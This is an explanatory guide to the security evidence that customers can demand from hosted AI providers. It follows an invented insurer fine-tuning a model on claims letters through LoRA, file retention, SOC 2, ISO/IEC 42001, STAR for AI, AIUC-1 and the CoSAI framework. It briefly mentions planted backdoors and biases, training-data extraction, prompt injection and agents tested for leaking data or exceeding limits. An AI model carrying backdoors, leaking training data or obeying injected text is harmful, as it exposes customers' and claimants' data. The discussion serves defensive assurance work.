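# What security evidence customers can demand from AI providers, and how fine-tuning on their own data changes it

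## The parties, the data and the kinds of evidence

Few organizations run large AI models themselves, because most lack the specialized chips and engineers needed. Instead, a company that has both (the provider) runs the model on its own machines and sells access over the internet. A business or public body (the customer) sends text, the model returns text, and the provider usually charges by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than the average English word. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement Model-as-a-Service. Many providers also sell fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on examples the customer uploads.

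The customer has to judge security from outside, using whatever evidence the provider will supply: contract clauses, audit reports, certificates and, in a few cases, cryptographic proofs. Some of this evidence proves much less than it appears to. Assurance is evidence that gives an outsider justified confidence in a security claim. Fine-tuning increases the risk, because the customer hands over its own data and gets back a model that nobody has tested.

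### What the customer buys and cannot see

Zhou and colleagues divide a hosted service into five layers. The provider runs the model, the software that schedules requests on shared chips, and the interface that checks who is calling, returns the answer and counts the tokens. The customer runs the application, which combines its own instructions with a user's question and any documents the model should consult. The last layer is whatever people or programs do with the output. The customer can see what the provider served and charged for only through the interface.

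Customers can't see the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its answers, or the data on which the provider trained it. They also can't see the machines that run the model or the other customers whose requests run on them. Providers have decent reasons for this. The weights are among their most valuable property, and letting customers see each other's activity would compromise everyone's privacy.

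Some developers publish their models' weights, which customers can download and study. However, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that customers still cannot know whether a hosting company runs those weights or a modified or substituted model under the same name. A test result or certificate that identifies a model only by its name may therefore describe a different model from the one that answers the customer's requests.

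An AI service involves more parties than the customer and provider who sign the contract. Resellers and gateways may sit between them. Upstream suppliers contribute training data and software, and the provider may pass customer data to other companies, known as subprocessors. Others involved are the application's users and the people described in the data, who may never have heard of the provider. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has published a framework for dividing security duties among the companies. Customers in finance, health care and government often buy a private deployment, in which the model runs in an environment they control or audit. This lets them check some things that they couldn't check on the shared service, which most customers use.

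### Fine-tuning, step by step

The running example is an invented insurer that wants a model to draft claims correspondence in its own style. It has 40,000 past claims letters of about 500 tokens each, some with medical details. A provider offers to fine-tune a hosted model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, making three passes through those letters. The request is ordinary. Thinking Machines, a company that sells fine-tuning, has listed Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a model of the same size, in its *Model Lineup* catalog.

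The insurer first turns its letters into examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer it wants, and uploads them as a file. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at 10 examples and reports improvements from as few as 50 to 100, so the insurer probably doesn't need all 40,000 letters.

Next the provider trains. It can adjust every weight in the model (full fine-tuning), or it can freeze the base model and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights stored separately. Together AI, another seller of fine-tuning, makes adapters the default. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model consists largely of matrices, big tables of weights, and LoRA replaces each matrix $W$ that it adapts with

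$$W' = W + BA$$

where $W$ stays fixed and training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ is $n \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$, with $r$ (the rank) far smaller than $n$. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives 32 as its service's default rank. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, that means about 524,000 trained numbers beside 67 million frozen ones. Applied to every matrix in the layers of Llama 3.3 70B, it comes to roughly 414 million added weights, or 0.6% of the model.

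An adapter of that size is ample for the insurer. Its letters contain 40,000 × 500 = 20 million tokens, and the *LoRA Primer*'s rough rule is that an adapter does well if it has at least as many weights as there are tokens in the answers it learns from. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters applied to all of a model's layers generally matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized data sets. They fell behind when the data exceeded their capacity and, in some settings, when each training step used a large batch of examples. Adapters applied only to the attention matrices did worse, even on small data sets.

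Three passes over 20 million tokens make 60 million. Under the formula in Together AI's *Pricing*, the insurer would pay for those 60 million plus any tokens used for validation. If the insurer turns off packing, which fits several short examples into one sequence, Together AI counts every letter at the maximum sequence length. With a maximum of 2,048 tokens, the same job comes to about 246 million.

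Training produces more stored files than the finished model. OpenAI saves a usable copy, called a checkpoint, at the end of each pass and keeps the last three, so a three-pass job would leave three versions of the model trained on the letters. Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) describes a system for training and serving very large numbers of adapters. Besides the adapter, the system stores the optimizer's state (running figures that steer each training step) and other records needed to resume the job. Finished adapters stay in shared storage, and the system loads copies into the serving machines' memory as requests arrive. Clearing those copies from an idle machine does not delete the stored files. Other companies' systems will differ in detail, but a customer who asks for "the model" to be deleted should probably specify which of these files it means.

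Finally, the provider serves the tuned model. The insurer puts the model's identifier in its requests, and the provider applies the matching adapter to a base model that many customers share. *DeltaServe* (2026) explains that current serving systems can run requests for different adapters through the base model in a single pass. This makes adapters cheap to serve, but it also means that software separates the insurer's requests from a stranger's while both run on the same chips at the same time. Training may also run on shared machines. Fireworks AI, for example, offers both a pooled service and reserved capacity.

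Providers differ on who holds the tuned model. Together AI's customers can download the adapter and run it on their own machines, according to Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025). OpenAI's customers get only an identifier. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Tuned models will stop working when their base models do, which for GPT-4.1 is January 14.

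### Four things to protect

When a customer only sends prompts, the prompts, the answers and the model's behavior are at risk. Fine-tuning also puts the uploaded files and the tuned model at risk.

The uploaded files are the easiest to understand. They are documents stored on someone else's disk, so the usual questions about access, encryption and deletion apply.

The tuned model may itself contain the documents. Thinking Machines cites research in which neural networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit per token. By that rough arithmetic, the insurer's adapter could hold around 830 million bits, while the letters amount to about 20 million. The 2-bit figure comes from artificial data and very long training, so it indicates capacity and doesn't predict how much an adapter will memorize. Still, the claimants can't rely on the adapter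 being too small to hold the letters. Zhou and colleagues consider fine-tuning data to be at greater risk than the base model's training data because it is small and heavily repeated. Deleting the upload but keeping the adapter may therefore leave part of the letters stored in the adapter.

The insurer keeps sending prompts and receiving answers for as long as it uses the service. Each new claim adds another person's details, so over a few years the prompts and answers could easily outgrow the original 40,000 letters.

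Behavior covers whether the model answers correctly, refuses what it should refuse, and has no hidden response to a trigger phrase. Fine-tuning is meant to change behavior, but it can change more than the customer intended, and a dishonest or compromised provider could also alter behavior on purpose. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list degraded service, planted biases and backdoors among the possibilities, and note that the customer of a closed model cannot independently check that the training followed the contract. Behavior overlaps here with what Zhou and colleagues call service integrity, which means that the model served and the usage billed match the contract.

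### Who would notice if it were false

Evidence about any of these things comes in five kinds: the provider's promise, its documents, an outside audit, the customer's own tests, and technical proof. One useful way to compare them is to ask who would find out if the claim were false. For example, the provider might tell the insurer that it erased all 40,000 letters when training ended, even though it had not.

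If the insurer has only a promise, such as a contract clause, the provider's own staff are the ones in a position to notice if it is broken. Outsiders would learn of it from a leak, a lawsuit or a whistleblower. The clause is still useful because it gives the insurer grounds to sue, but it is weak evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, given how that has gone in other industries.

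Documents give a careful reader more to check. The insurer might compare the provider's retention policy with its description of the training system and find that the policy covers uploaded files but not checkpoints. However, a consistent set of false documents would pass this comparison, and the law sometimes requires no stronger evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence that AI rules accept, distinguishes legal sufficiency, where a provider can satisfy a statute with its own declarations, from verification feasibility, where an independent party can check the claim.

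An outside auditor can examine the systems directly. It could pick a sample of finished jobs and search the storage for data that should have been deleted, and it would notice the insurer's letters if they fell within the sample, period and scope of the audit. How much its opinion relies on the provider's own statements depends on its access. The assurance process in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for instance, includes interviews. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the leading AI developers, of which only the highest rules out serious deception by the audited company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. They also warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change often.

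The insurer would catch the lie with its own tests if the lie shows at the interface. It can request the uploaded file by its identifier and see whether it gets an error. An error would show that the file is no longer available through the interface, but a copy could still exist on a backup disk. Tests of the model's behavior are also limited. Jin and colleagues observe that they cover only known attack patterns and cannot establish how the provider trained the model. Research offers customers little else. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 published defenses against a prying or dishonest provider, and a customer could run six of them without the provider's help. Five of those six alter the text before the customer sends it. The sixth is a test that compares the hosted model's output with output from a reference copy of the weights.

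Technical proof replaces trust in the provider with trust in mathematics or in a chip. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which a sealed-off area of a processor runs a safety test on a model and signs a statement containing fingerprints (hashes) of the weights and the test code. Anyone with the signed statement can check which test was run on which model, while the weights stay secret. A false statement would fail this check, assuming the hardware is sound. However, the provider has to build all this. Zhou and colleagues reviewed ten cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider, and a customer could adopt none of them without the provider's help.

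A hardware signature can show which software ran, but even this technical proof cannot rule out that someone had copied the file of letters beforehand, unless the letters were never readable outside the sealed hardware. A good audit is therefore probably the best available evidence of deletion. To identify the model that answered a given prompt, however, a hardware signature would be better than any audit. Which of the five kinds of evidence is best depends on what the customer wants to verify.

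### When a demand is reasonable

A customer could ask for any of this, and a large one may get some of it by sheer bargaining power. Whether the demand is reasonable is a separate matter. The test below is a working definition for the cases that follow, and no law or standard prescribes it. A demand is reasonable if:

1. it concerns a risk that the customer cannot control itself;
2. the provider can meet it without exposing its weights or its other customers;
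3. someone other than the provider could catch a false answer;
4. its cost fits the harm at stake.

The insurer can reduce some of its risk itself by removing names and diagnoses from the letters before uploading them, and by testing whether 500 letters would work as well as 40,000. It should do both before asking the provider for special protection of data it didn't need to upload. It can't control whether another customer's request can reach its adapter, so it can fairly ask the provider for evidence about that separation.

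Providers must protect their model weights and their other customers, so they cannot hand over some evidence, such as a copy of a closed model or the raw access logs of a shared machine. Customers can usually still get the underlying question answered, because an auditor can read those logs under a duty of confidence and report the findings.

Many questions in a typical security questionnaire fail the requirement that an outsider could catch a false answer. Any provider will say yes to "Do you follow industry best practice?", and nobody could show that the answer is wrong. An auditor could, however, check the answer to "Which companies received our file, and on what dates?" against the records. A promise barely qualifies, and only if the contract also includes a right to inspect or a duty to report breaches.

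The strongest evidence tends to be too slow or expensive to produce. Jin and colleagues cite a cryptographic method that can take up to 15 minutes to prove a single token of output from a model of 13 billion parameters. Proving one 500-token letter would then take about five days, on a model less than a fifth the size of the insurer's. No harm that a single claims letter could do would justify that much computing. An annual audit of how the provider keeps its customers separate could be justified when medical details are involved, particularly as the provider can spread the cost across everyone it serves. A florist who tunes a model on product descriptions could reasonably rely on the contract alone.

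## Audit reports and certificates: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001, STAR for AI and AIUC-1

An outside auditor can examine systems that the customer will never see, and many providers already have an audit report to send. Customers usually ask first for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which represents US accountants, created the format for companies that handle other companies' data. *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026) reports that large buyers increasingly rely on it when they choose suppliers. Three newer documents deal specifically with AI: an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a STAR for AI listing and an AIUC-1 certificate. A provider could hold all four without anyone outside the company having checked what happens to a fine-tuning file after the upload.

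### How to read a SOC 2 report

Providers normally release a SOC 2 report only to customers and prospective customers who agree to keep it confidential. The auditor's opinion takes up a few pages. The rest is a statement by the provider's management, a description of the system and, in a Type 2 report, a long table of controls, tests and results. Most of what buyers need is in the description and the table, which busy buyers may skip if they read only the opinion.

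For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the provider had suitable controls in place on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether those controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. Suppose two managers must approve any engineer's access to customers' files. A Type 1 auditor would read the rule and look at the system that enforces it. A Type 2 auditor would also pick some engineers who received access during the period and check whether both managers had approved it. If the provider stopped following the rule partway through the period, only the Type 2 auditor could notice.

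Both types measure the provider against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Only security is compulsory, and the provider decides which of the others to include. This matters for fine-tuning because the criteria on disposing of confidential and personal information belong to the confidentiality and privacy categories. A report on security alone can show no problems even if the auditor never checked whether the provider deletes customers' files.

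The SOC 2 criteria are broad goals, such as restricting access to authorized people. The provider writes its own controls to meet them, and the auditor judges whether those controls are good enough. Two providers with clean reports may therefore have quite different controls. One might encrypt each customer's training files with a separate key, while another uses one key for everything and relies on access rules.

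The auditor's opinion covers only what is in the system description. AI companies launch products more often than they are audited, so a report on "the API platform" may leave out a fine-tuning service added later. The AICPA has separate criteria for writing these descriptions. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported in November that the AICPA wants to update them too.

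The auditor notes any exceptions in the table of tests. An exception is a case where a control didn't work, such as 2 of 25 departed employees keeping their access for a week after leaving. An auditor can still give a clean ("unqualified") opinion if the exceptions are too minor to prevent the criteria from being met, so a clean opinion doesn't mean that every test passed.

Nor does a table without exceptions mean that the control never failed, because auditors work from samples. Suppose a provider fails to delete the files from 2% of its finished fine-tuning jobs, and the auditor checks 25 jobs at random. The chance that all 25 look fine is

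$$0.98^{25} \approx 0.60$$

so the auditor would miss the problem about 60% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability would take a sample of 149 jobs. If software does the deleting, the auditor may test just one job, on the reasoning that the program does the same thing every time. That is sensible as long as the program really does treat every job alike and nobody has changed it since.

Most AI providers rent at least some of their machines from other companies, and their audits usually leave out these subprocessors, which auditors call the carve-out method. The report then names the subprocessors, or at least describes their services, and lists the controls that the provider assumes they have. Customers need each subprocessor's own report to learn whether those controls exist. The inclusive method covers the subprocessors' controls in the same audit, but it requires their cooperation.

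The report also includes a short, easily missed list of controls that the customer is supposed to run, known as complementary user entity controls. Typical ones are protecting the service's access keys and removing the accounts of staff who leave. If an employee of the insurer accidentally publishes a key, a stranger may be able to use the tuned model even though all of the provider's controls work as described.

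### No AI criteria yet

SOC 2 currently has no criteria specific to AI. The AICPA has proposed a revision that, according to Umesh, would add material on data poisoning, prompt manipulation, model monitoring and training data management, among other AI topics. The AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group wrote the draft (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*), and comments are due by January 15, 2027 (AICPA news release, October 28, 2026, carried by Targeted News Service). If the AICPA approves the revision, it will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, although auditors may adopt it earlier.

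Even then, a clean report may not mean that the provider has controls against poisoning. The AI material consists of points of focus, considerations listed under each criterion to help people apply it. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a provider's controls need not address every point. The provider and auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion as a whole. The AICPA's last update also revised the points of focus and left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022). A customer reading a report under the new rules would still have to check the table of tests for a control on training data.

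In the meantime, auditors fit AI into the general criteria. Baker Tilly, an accounting firm that performs these audits, says SOC 2 controls can include access to model code and data sets, versioning of model changes and logging of model behavior. Under processing integrity, the category about whether a system processes data accurately and with authorization, a provider might commit to training only on approved data and to testing its models for accuracy and bias. These controls are useful, but the report includes them only if the provider chose to include them. Practice also seems unsettled, as KPMG has offered accountants a webcast on when AI is relevant to a SOC examination.

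An auditor can therefore carefully audit an AI provider without testing anything specific to AI. The insurer's letters are stored much like any other company's files, so ordinary SOC 2 controls suit them well. But those controls were not designed for the adapter, which may also contain parts of the letters. The provider's rules for "customer data" may not cover adapters, so the insurer should ask how the provider defines the term.

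### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to manage its work with AI. To meet the standard, a provider must name the people responsible for AI, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, check whether they work, and fix any that don't. An annex lists controls to consider, including some on the quality and origin of data. The provider records in a statement of applicability which of these controls it uses and why it left out the others.

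An outside certification body audits all this and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years with a lighter audit each year. Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. Sensiba, an audit firm, says the US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. Many of the auditors have therefore audited against the standard for two years or less.

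The certificate shows that the provider has a process for deciding how to handle AI risks and that an auditor found the process in use. It doesn't show that the decisions were good or that a model can withstand an attack. The standard sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed. A provider could assess the risk that someone extracts training data from a tuned model, judge it acceptable, record the decision properly, and keep its certificate. An auditor checking the insurer's provider would ask to see the risk assessment but wouldn't have to try extracting a claims letter.

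That is still useful, because a company with no process would probably never have considered the risk, and the insurer could ask to see the assessment. The certificate is usually a page or two long, so the customer should also request the statement of applicability and check that the certificate's scope includes the fine-tuning service. A certificate for "development of AI models" could cover the laboratory but not the service customers use to upload their data.

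### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The AI Controls Matrix is much more specific about models. It is a catalog of security controls from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit industry body, which released version 1.1 in June 2026. CSA publishes separate auditing guidelines for each kind of organization, including model developers, companies that build applications on models, and customers. A companion questionnaire turns the controls into questions for a provider to answer.

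STAR for AI is CSA's program for publishing the results. At Level 1 the provider fills in the questionnaire itself and CSA lists the answers in a public registry. A Level 1 listing therefore consists of the provider's own documents, although rivals and former employees might spot a false answer once it is public. Level 2 involves an outside assessor. A buyer who sees only "STAR for AI" on a provider's website should find out the level and, for Level 2, ask which controls the assessor tested.

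The controls are often general. Control A&A-02 reads: "Conduct independent audit and assurance assessments according to relevant standards at least annually." The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) add details specific to AI. For this control, the auditor must confirm that "model training environments, data pipelines, and deployment infrastructure are within audit scope." An auditor who did this properly would settle one of the insurer's main doubts about a SOC 2 report, namely whether the audit covered the machines that train on its letters.

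For control AIS-04, which covers secure development, the Cloud Security Alliance tells the auditor to obtain a full inventory of the models that the provider developed or changed during the audit period, including "fine-tuned models". The auditor should compare the inventory with the logs of training jobs to see whether any models are missing. The auditor then checks a sample for evidence that each model was tested against attacks, evaluated for privacy and assessed for bias before release. Weights and checkpoints should be "signed, version-controlled, and validated prior to deployment." With a signature, the serving system can check before it loads an adapter whether someone has altered or replaced the file.

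For AIS-05, on security testing, the auditor checks that the provider tests its models against attacks including poisoning and extraction, and that it addresses any problems it finds. This check comes closest to covering the risks of fine-tuning. However, "extraction" can mean either getting a model to reveal its training data or using its answers to copy it, so a provider could satisfy an auditor by testing only for copying.

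It is unclear how this works for a fine-tuning service. The guidelines seem to be written for a company that trains a modest number of models and reviews each one before release. A service that trains models for customers may create thousands in a month, and probably few providers run a privacy evaluation on each. A provider might reasonably tell its auditor that tuned models belong to the customers and should be left out of the inventory. The insurer should ask whether the inventory included them.

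Customers who collect several certificates may also have less independent evidence than they think. Under A&A-02, the Cloud Security Alliance has the auditor obtain any reports the provider already has, such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. This saves money, but if the second auditor relies heavily on the first one's work, a mistake in the first audit can carry over into the second.

The Cloud Security Alliance also expects customers to do some work. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell auditors to confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on its provider's audits. A customer should put its audit requirements into the contract, ask providers for their assurance documents and review them. It should also have a way to respond when the provider updates or retrains a model, including a fallback if the new version causes problems. The insurer could meet most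 of these expectations by making one employee responsible for them and scheduling the reviews.

### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 puts more weight on testing the product itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote it for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions, such as updating a record or sending an email, as well as to write text. Fieldguide (2026), a company that sells agents to accounting firms, announced in May that it had been certified and lists the subjects covered as data protection, operational boundaries, attack resistance and error prevention. The auditor was Schellman, a cybersecurity audit firm and the first firm authorized to audit against the standard.

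In the technical tests, the assessor tries to make the agent do things it shouldn't, such as reveal data or act outside its limits. The results show whether the agent resisted these attacks, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't show. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited AIUC-1 auditor, says that the tests repeat every quarter and that AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. Quarterly testing is still slow given how often AI systems change, but it is a clear improvement on annual testing.

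Zeltser, who has written about security certifications for years, points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results. Zeltser also notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the standard's requirements on safety and effects on society. A buyer should therefore ask what testing was done in those areas. It would also help to know how many attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded, and which version of the model the agent was using.

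In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would pair the SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1. They describe the result as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The combination makes sense because a SOC 2 auditor examines how the company controls its staff and machines, while AIUC-1 testers examine what the agent does under pressure.

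An AIUC-1 certificate is of limited use to the insurer because it covers a particular agent, while the insurer is buying a training service. If the provider has certified its own customer-support agent, the testers didn't examine the model that will draft claims letters, because it didn't exist yet. Even if the certified agent was built on the same base model, the insurer can't assume that its results still hold after fine-tuning. AIUC-1 would be more useful for the insurer's own drafting tool, if that tool ever starts sending letters without a human reading them first.

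### Who counts as an independent auditor

For all of these documents, the provider normally chooses and pays the auditor. Accountants have long faced this conflict of interest and have rules for it. A SOC 2 auditor must be a licensed accountant, independent of the company under audit, and other firms periodically review the auditor's work. In August 2026, the AICPA was considering how private equity and technology affect these rules (Cohn, 2026, *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*). Rules for people who test AI models are much less developed.

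On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories call it "morally binding", and outside audits are one of its four layers, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to the companies as "police yourselves." The accord gives customers no right to see an audit, since nobody can enforce it.

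The accord asks companies to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether their safeguards work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to do this, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a rigorous assessor while another hires the firm that helped design its safeguards and limits what it examines, and both would have met the commitment. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work. The report should also state what the assessor left out.

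The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells these audits. Schellman promotes AIUC-1 on its website, and the article praises the pairing of AIUC-1 with SOC 2. Stricter rules on who may assess AI companies would probably bring the firm more business and keep out some competitors. Readers can still check the objection without trusting Desai, because the accord is public and they can look for a definition in it. The proposed remedy deserves more suspicion, because accreditation shows that a firm follows proper procedures but is weak evidence that its staff can break a model. Desai partly concedes this, writing that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals automatically qualify to assess every aspect of an AI system.

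According to *AIUC-1*, an entry in an anonymous wiki and so a weak source, AIUC both writes the standard and issues the certificates, while a separate auditor gathers the evidence. For SOC 2, by contrast, the AICPA writes the criteria but the accounting firm signs the opinion. An outside auditor may help, but a body that issues certificates under its own standard has some reason not to make the standard too hard to pass.

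The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published two weeks before the accord, warns more broadly that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks and "do more to protect AI companies than people." Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Better-qualified auditors wouldn't have fixed that, because the problem was what the law required them to examine. The same is true of a SOC 2 report that omits fine-tuning. For a customer, I would put scope ahead of independence, because an audit of the wrong system doesn't help even if the auditor is honest and expert.

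Supply is another constraint, since a customer who insists today on an independent assessor with expertise in attacking models may have few to choose from. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms made up a fairly small part of that market and faced many barriers. The department thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down.

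### The insurer reads a clean report

Suppose the provider sends the insurer a SOC 2 Type 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026. It covers security and confidentiality, the opinion is unqualified, and the table shows no exceptions.

The insurer now knows that a licensed accounting firm tested the controls in the table over twelve months and found no failures in its samples. These controls may cover who can open customers' files, how the provider encrypts storage, and how it approves software changes. The insurer also knows which duties the provider has left to the insurer. This is good evidence that the provider runs a reasonably disciplined operation, and much better evidence than a completed questionnaire.

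It doesn't yet know much about the fine-tuning service. It should ask the provider:

1. Does the system description include fine-tuning, and the machines that do the training?
2. Do the deletion controls cover checkpoints, adapters and the optimizer's state, or only the uploaded file? Did the auditor's sample include any fine-tuning jobs?
3. Which control keeps other customers' requests away from the insurer's adapter, and how did the auditor test it? Looking at a settings page is weaker evidence than trying to reach one customer's adapter from another's account.
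4. Which subprocessors will handle the letters, and can the insurer see their reports?
5. What has changed since June 2026? Providers often cover such a gap with a "bridge letter", but the provider signs it, so it is only a promise.
6. Has anyone tested whether models tuned on this service reveal their training data, or whether their safeguards survive the tuning? Who did the tests, and on which base model?

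For the first three questions, the insurer should ask for the page or control number in the report. This takes the provider a few minutes and makes a vague or false answer easy to catch. Answering the sixth will probably require evidence from outside the SOC 2 report, and the insurer may have to test its own tuned model to get it.

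## The CoSAI framework for dividing responsibility

A SOC 2 report lists the controls that the provider expects its customer to run, but each provider writes its own list. A customer needs something to compare that list with to judge whether it is fair. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, which the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved on May 26, 2026, could serve as that comparison. The framework is useful for most of what a customer does with AI, but it covers fine-tuning mainly in one row of one table, and that row is hard to apply.

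### The cloud rule

Cloud companies have long secured the platform themselves and left customers to secure what they put on it. In AWS's *Security*, for example, Amazon's cloud business is responsible for the buildings, the host operating system and the virtualization layer, which lets several customers share a machine.

The customer's share of responsibility depends on what it rents. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* distinguishes three arrangements. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents machines and manages the operating system, applications and data. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also manages the operating system. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished product such as Microsoft 365 and is responsible for the least.

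For AI, Microsoft applies the rule to three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for it. That is sensible when one party performs the task, but a tuned model is often the work of three. One company trained the base model, another runs the fine-tuning job, and the customer supplies the examples. If the model then leaks a claimant's diagnosis, each party can plausibly blame the other two.

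### Five layers and one accountable party

CoSAI expands the three layers to five:

1. AI Business and Usage: the customer's policies, staff training and legal compliance.
2. AI Information: the data, its classification and who may see it.
3. AI Application: the software around the model, including its filters and its connections to other systems.
4. AI Platform: the machines and services that train, tune and run models.
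5. AI Model Provider: the development of the base model, including its training data and the documentation of its weaknesses.

The framework also defines four operating models. AI-SaaS is a finished application such as ChatGPT. AI-PaaS is a platform, such as AWS Bedrock, where customers build their own applications, and Agent-PaaS is one for building agents. Under IaaS, the customer runs the model on rented machines. The customer's duties generally grow in that order.

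The summary table for these models is confusing because it marks every IaaS layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". The legend defines the first as meaning that the customer is fully accountable and the second as meaning that the provider owns and operates the layer, which can't both be true of the same component. CoSAI may have meant that each side looks after its own part. The detailed tables in the appendix are clearer.

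The framework's central principle is that "there should be exactly one accountable party per activity". CoSAI assigns roles in the style of a RACI chart, a common management tool in which the "responsible" party does the work and the "accountable" party answers for the result. Several parties may share responsibility for the same activity.

CoSAI gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that reveals personal data after a prompt injection, which is text written to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Four parties share responsibility for the incident, with each component assigned to one of them. The model's developer is responsible for the model's vulnerability to such text and for documenting it. The platform provider is responsible for tenant isolation, which limits the damage. The application developer is responsible for the missing filters and for giving the chatbot access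 to the data, and the organization that deployed it is responsible for classifying the data and planning for incidents.

### What the framework says about fine-tuning

For "Model Fine-tuning & Customization", CoSAI makes the model provider accountable and the application developer responsible. Everyone else, including the platform provider, only supports them.

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes Llama 3.3 70B on another company's platform. Read literally, the row makes Meta answer for the result, even though Meta wouldn't know that the job existed and couldn't inspect the letters or the adapter. The company that ran the training would have a supporting role.

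The definitions allow other readings. A "model provider" can be anyone who tunes models or adapts them to a particular field, including those who significantly modify a model "for distribution". The platform provider might qualify because it runs the tuning, and so might the insurer because it ordered the tuning, although the insurer doesn't plan to distribute the model. The definition of an application developer is also inconclusive, because it covers "light customization", with writing prompts and retrieving documents as the examples, and fine-tuning is arguably heavier than that. Depending on the reading, the insurer is accountable for everything, or it does the work while another party is accountable for it.

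ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, seems to give a firmer answer. In an example from AI News, a financial firm that tunes an open-source model to catch fraud is both developer and system operator under the standard. Giving the firm both roles is the better starting point because it chose the data and decided to train. This fits less well when the provider runs the training and keeps the weights.

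CoSAI is clearer on training data. Its most detailed rules, such as verifying licenses and tracing data from its source to the final model, apply to developers of base models. But any organization that supplies training data is a "data provider" and must check the data's quality, record where it came from, protect privacy and manage classification. The insurer fits this description when it uploads 40,000 letters.

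The framework barely covers the tuned model itself, and none of its tables has a row for storing, protecting or deleting it. The insurer can partly infer who is responsible from the row on access management, where the organization using the system is accountable and the platform provider does the work. The company that serves the model must also check it for tampering before loading it. But the framework doesn't assign responsibility for deleting an old adapter or the checkpoints from a finished job.

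### The insurer before and after fine-tuning

First suppose the insurer subscribes to a finished application for drafting claims letters. The insurer decides who may use the tool, trains those users, sets the business rules and controls what data they enter. The provider handles nearly everything else. AWS divides responsibility in much the same way. Customers of finished applications control their data, and the provider controls the application and even any fine-tuned model behind it.

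If the insurer fine-tunes a model on a platform and builds its own drafting tool, it becomes a data provider and an application developer as well as the organization using the system. It is then responsible for the tool's design, filters and connections to the claims database. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* says the customer controls the application, the training data and the customized model.

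The insurer has only limited control over the finished model, because AWS keeps the model's files in storage that AWS controls, and the insurer never holds them. However, the insurer can have the files encrypted with a key that it manages, and the key's policy determines which accounts may use the model. Withdrawing those permissions should stop the model from being used.

The table below applies CoSAI's division to both situations and fills the gaps with cloud providers' guidance. The last column comes from Nscale's *Shared Responsibility Model*, which sets out who does what in the AI cloud company's fine-tuning service.

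| Duty | Insurer uses a finished application | Insurer fine-tunes on a platform | Nscale's division for fine-tuning |
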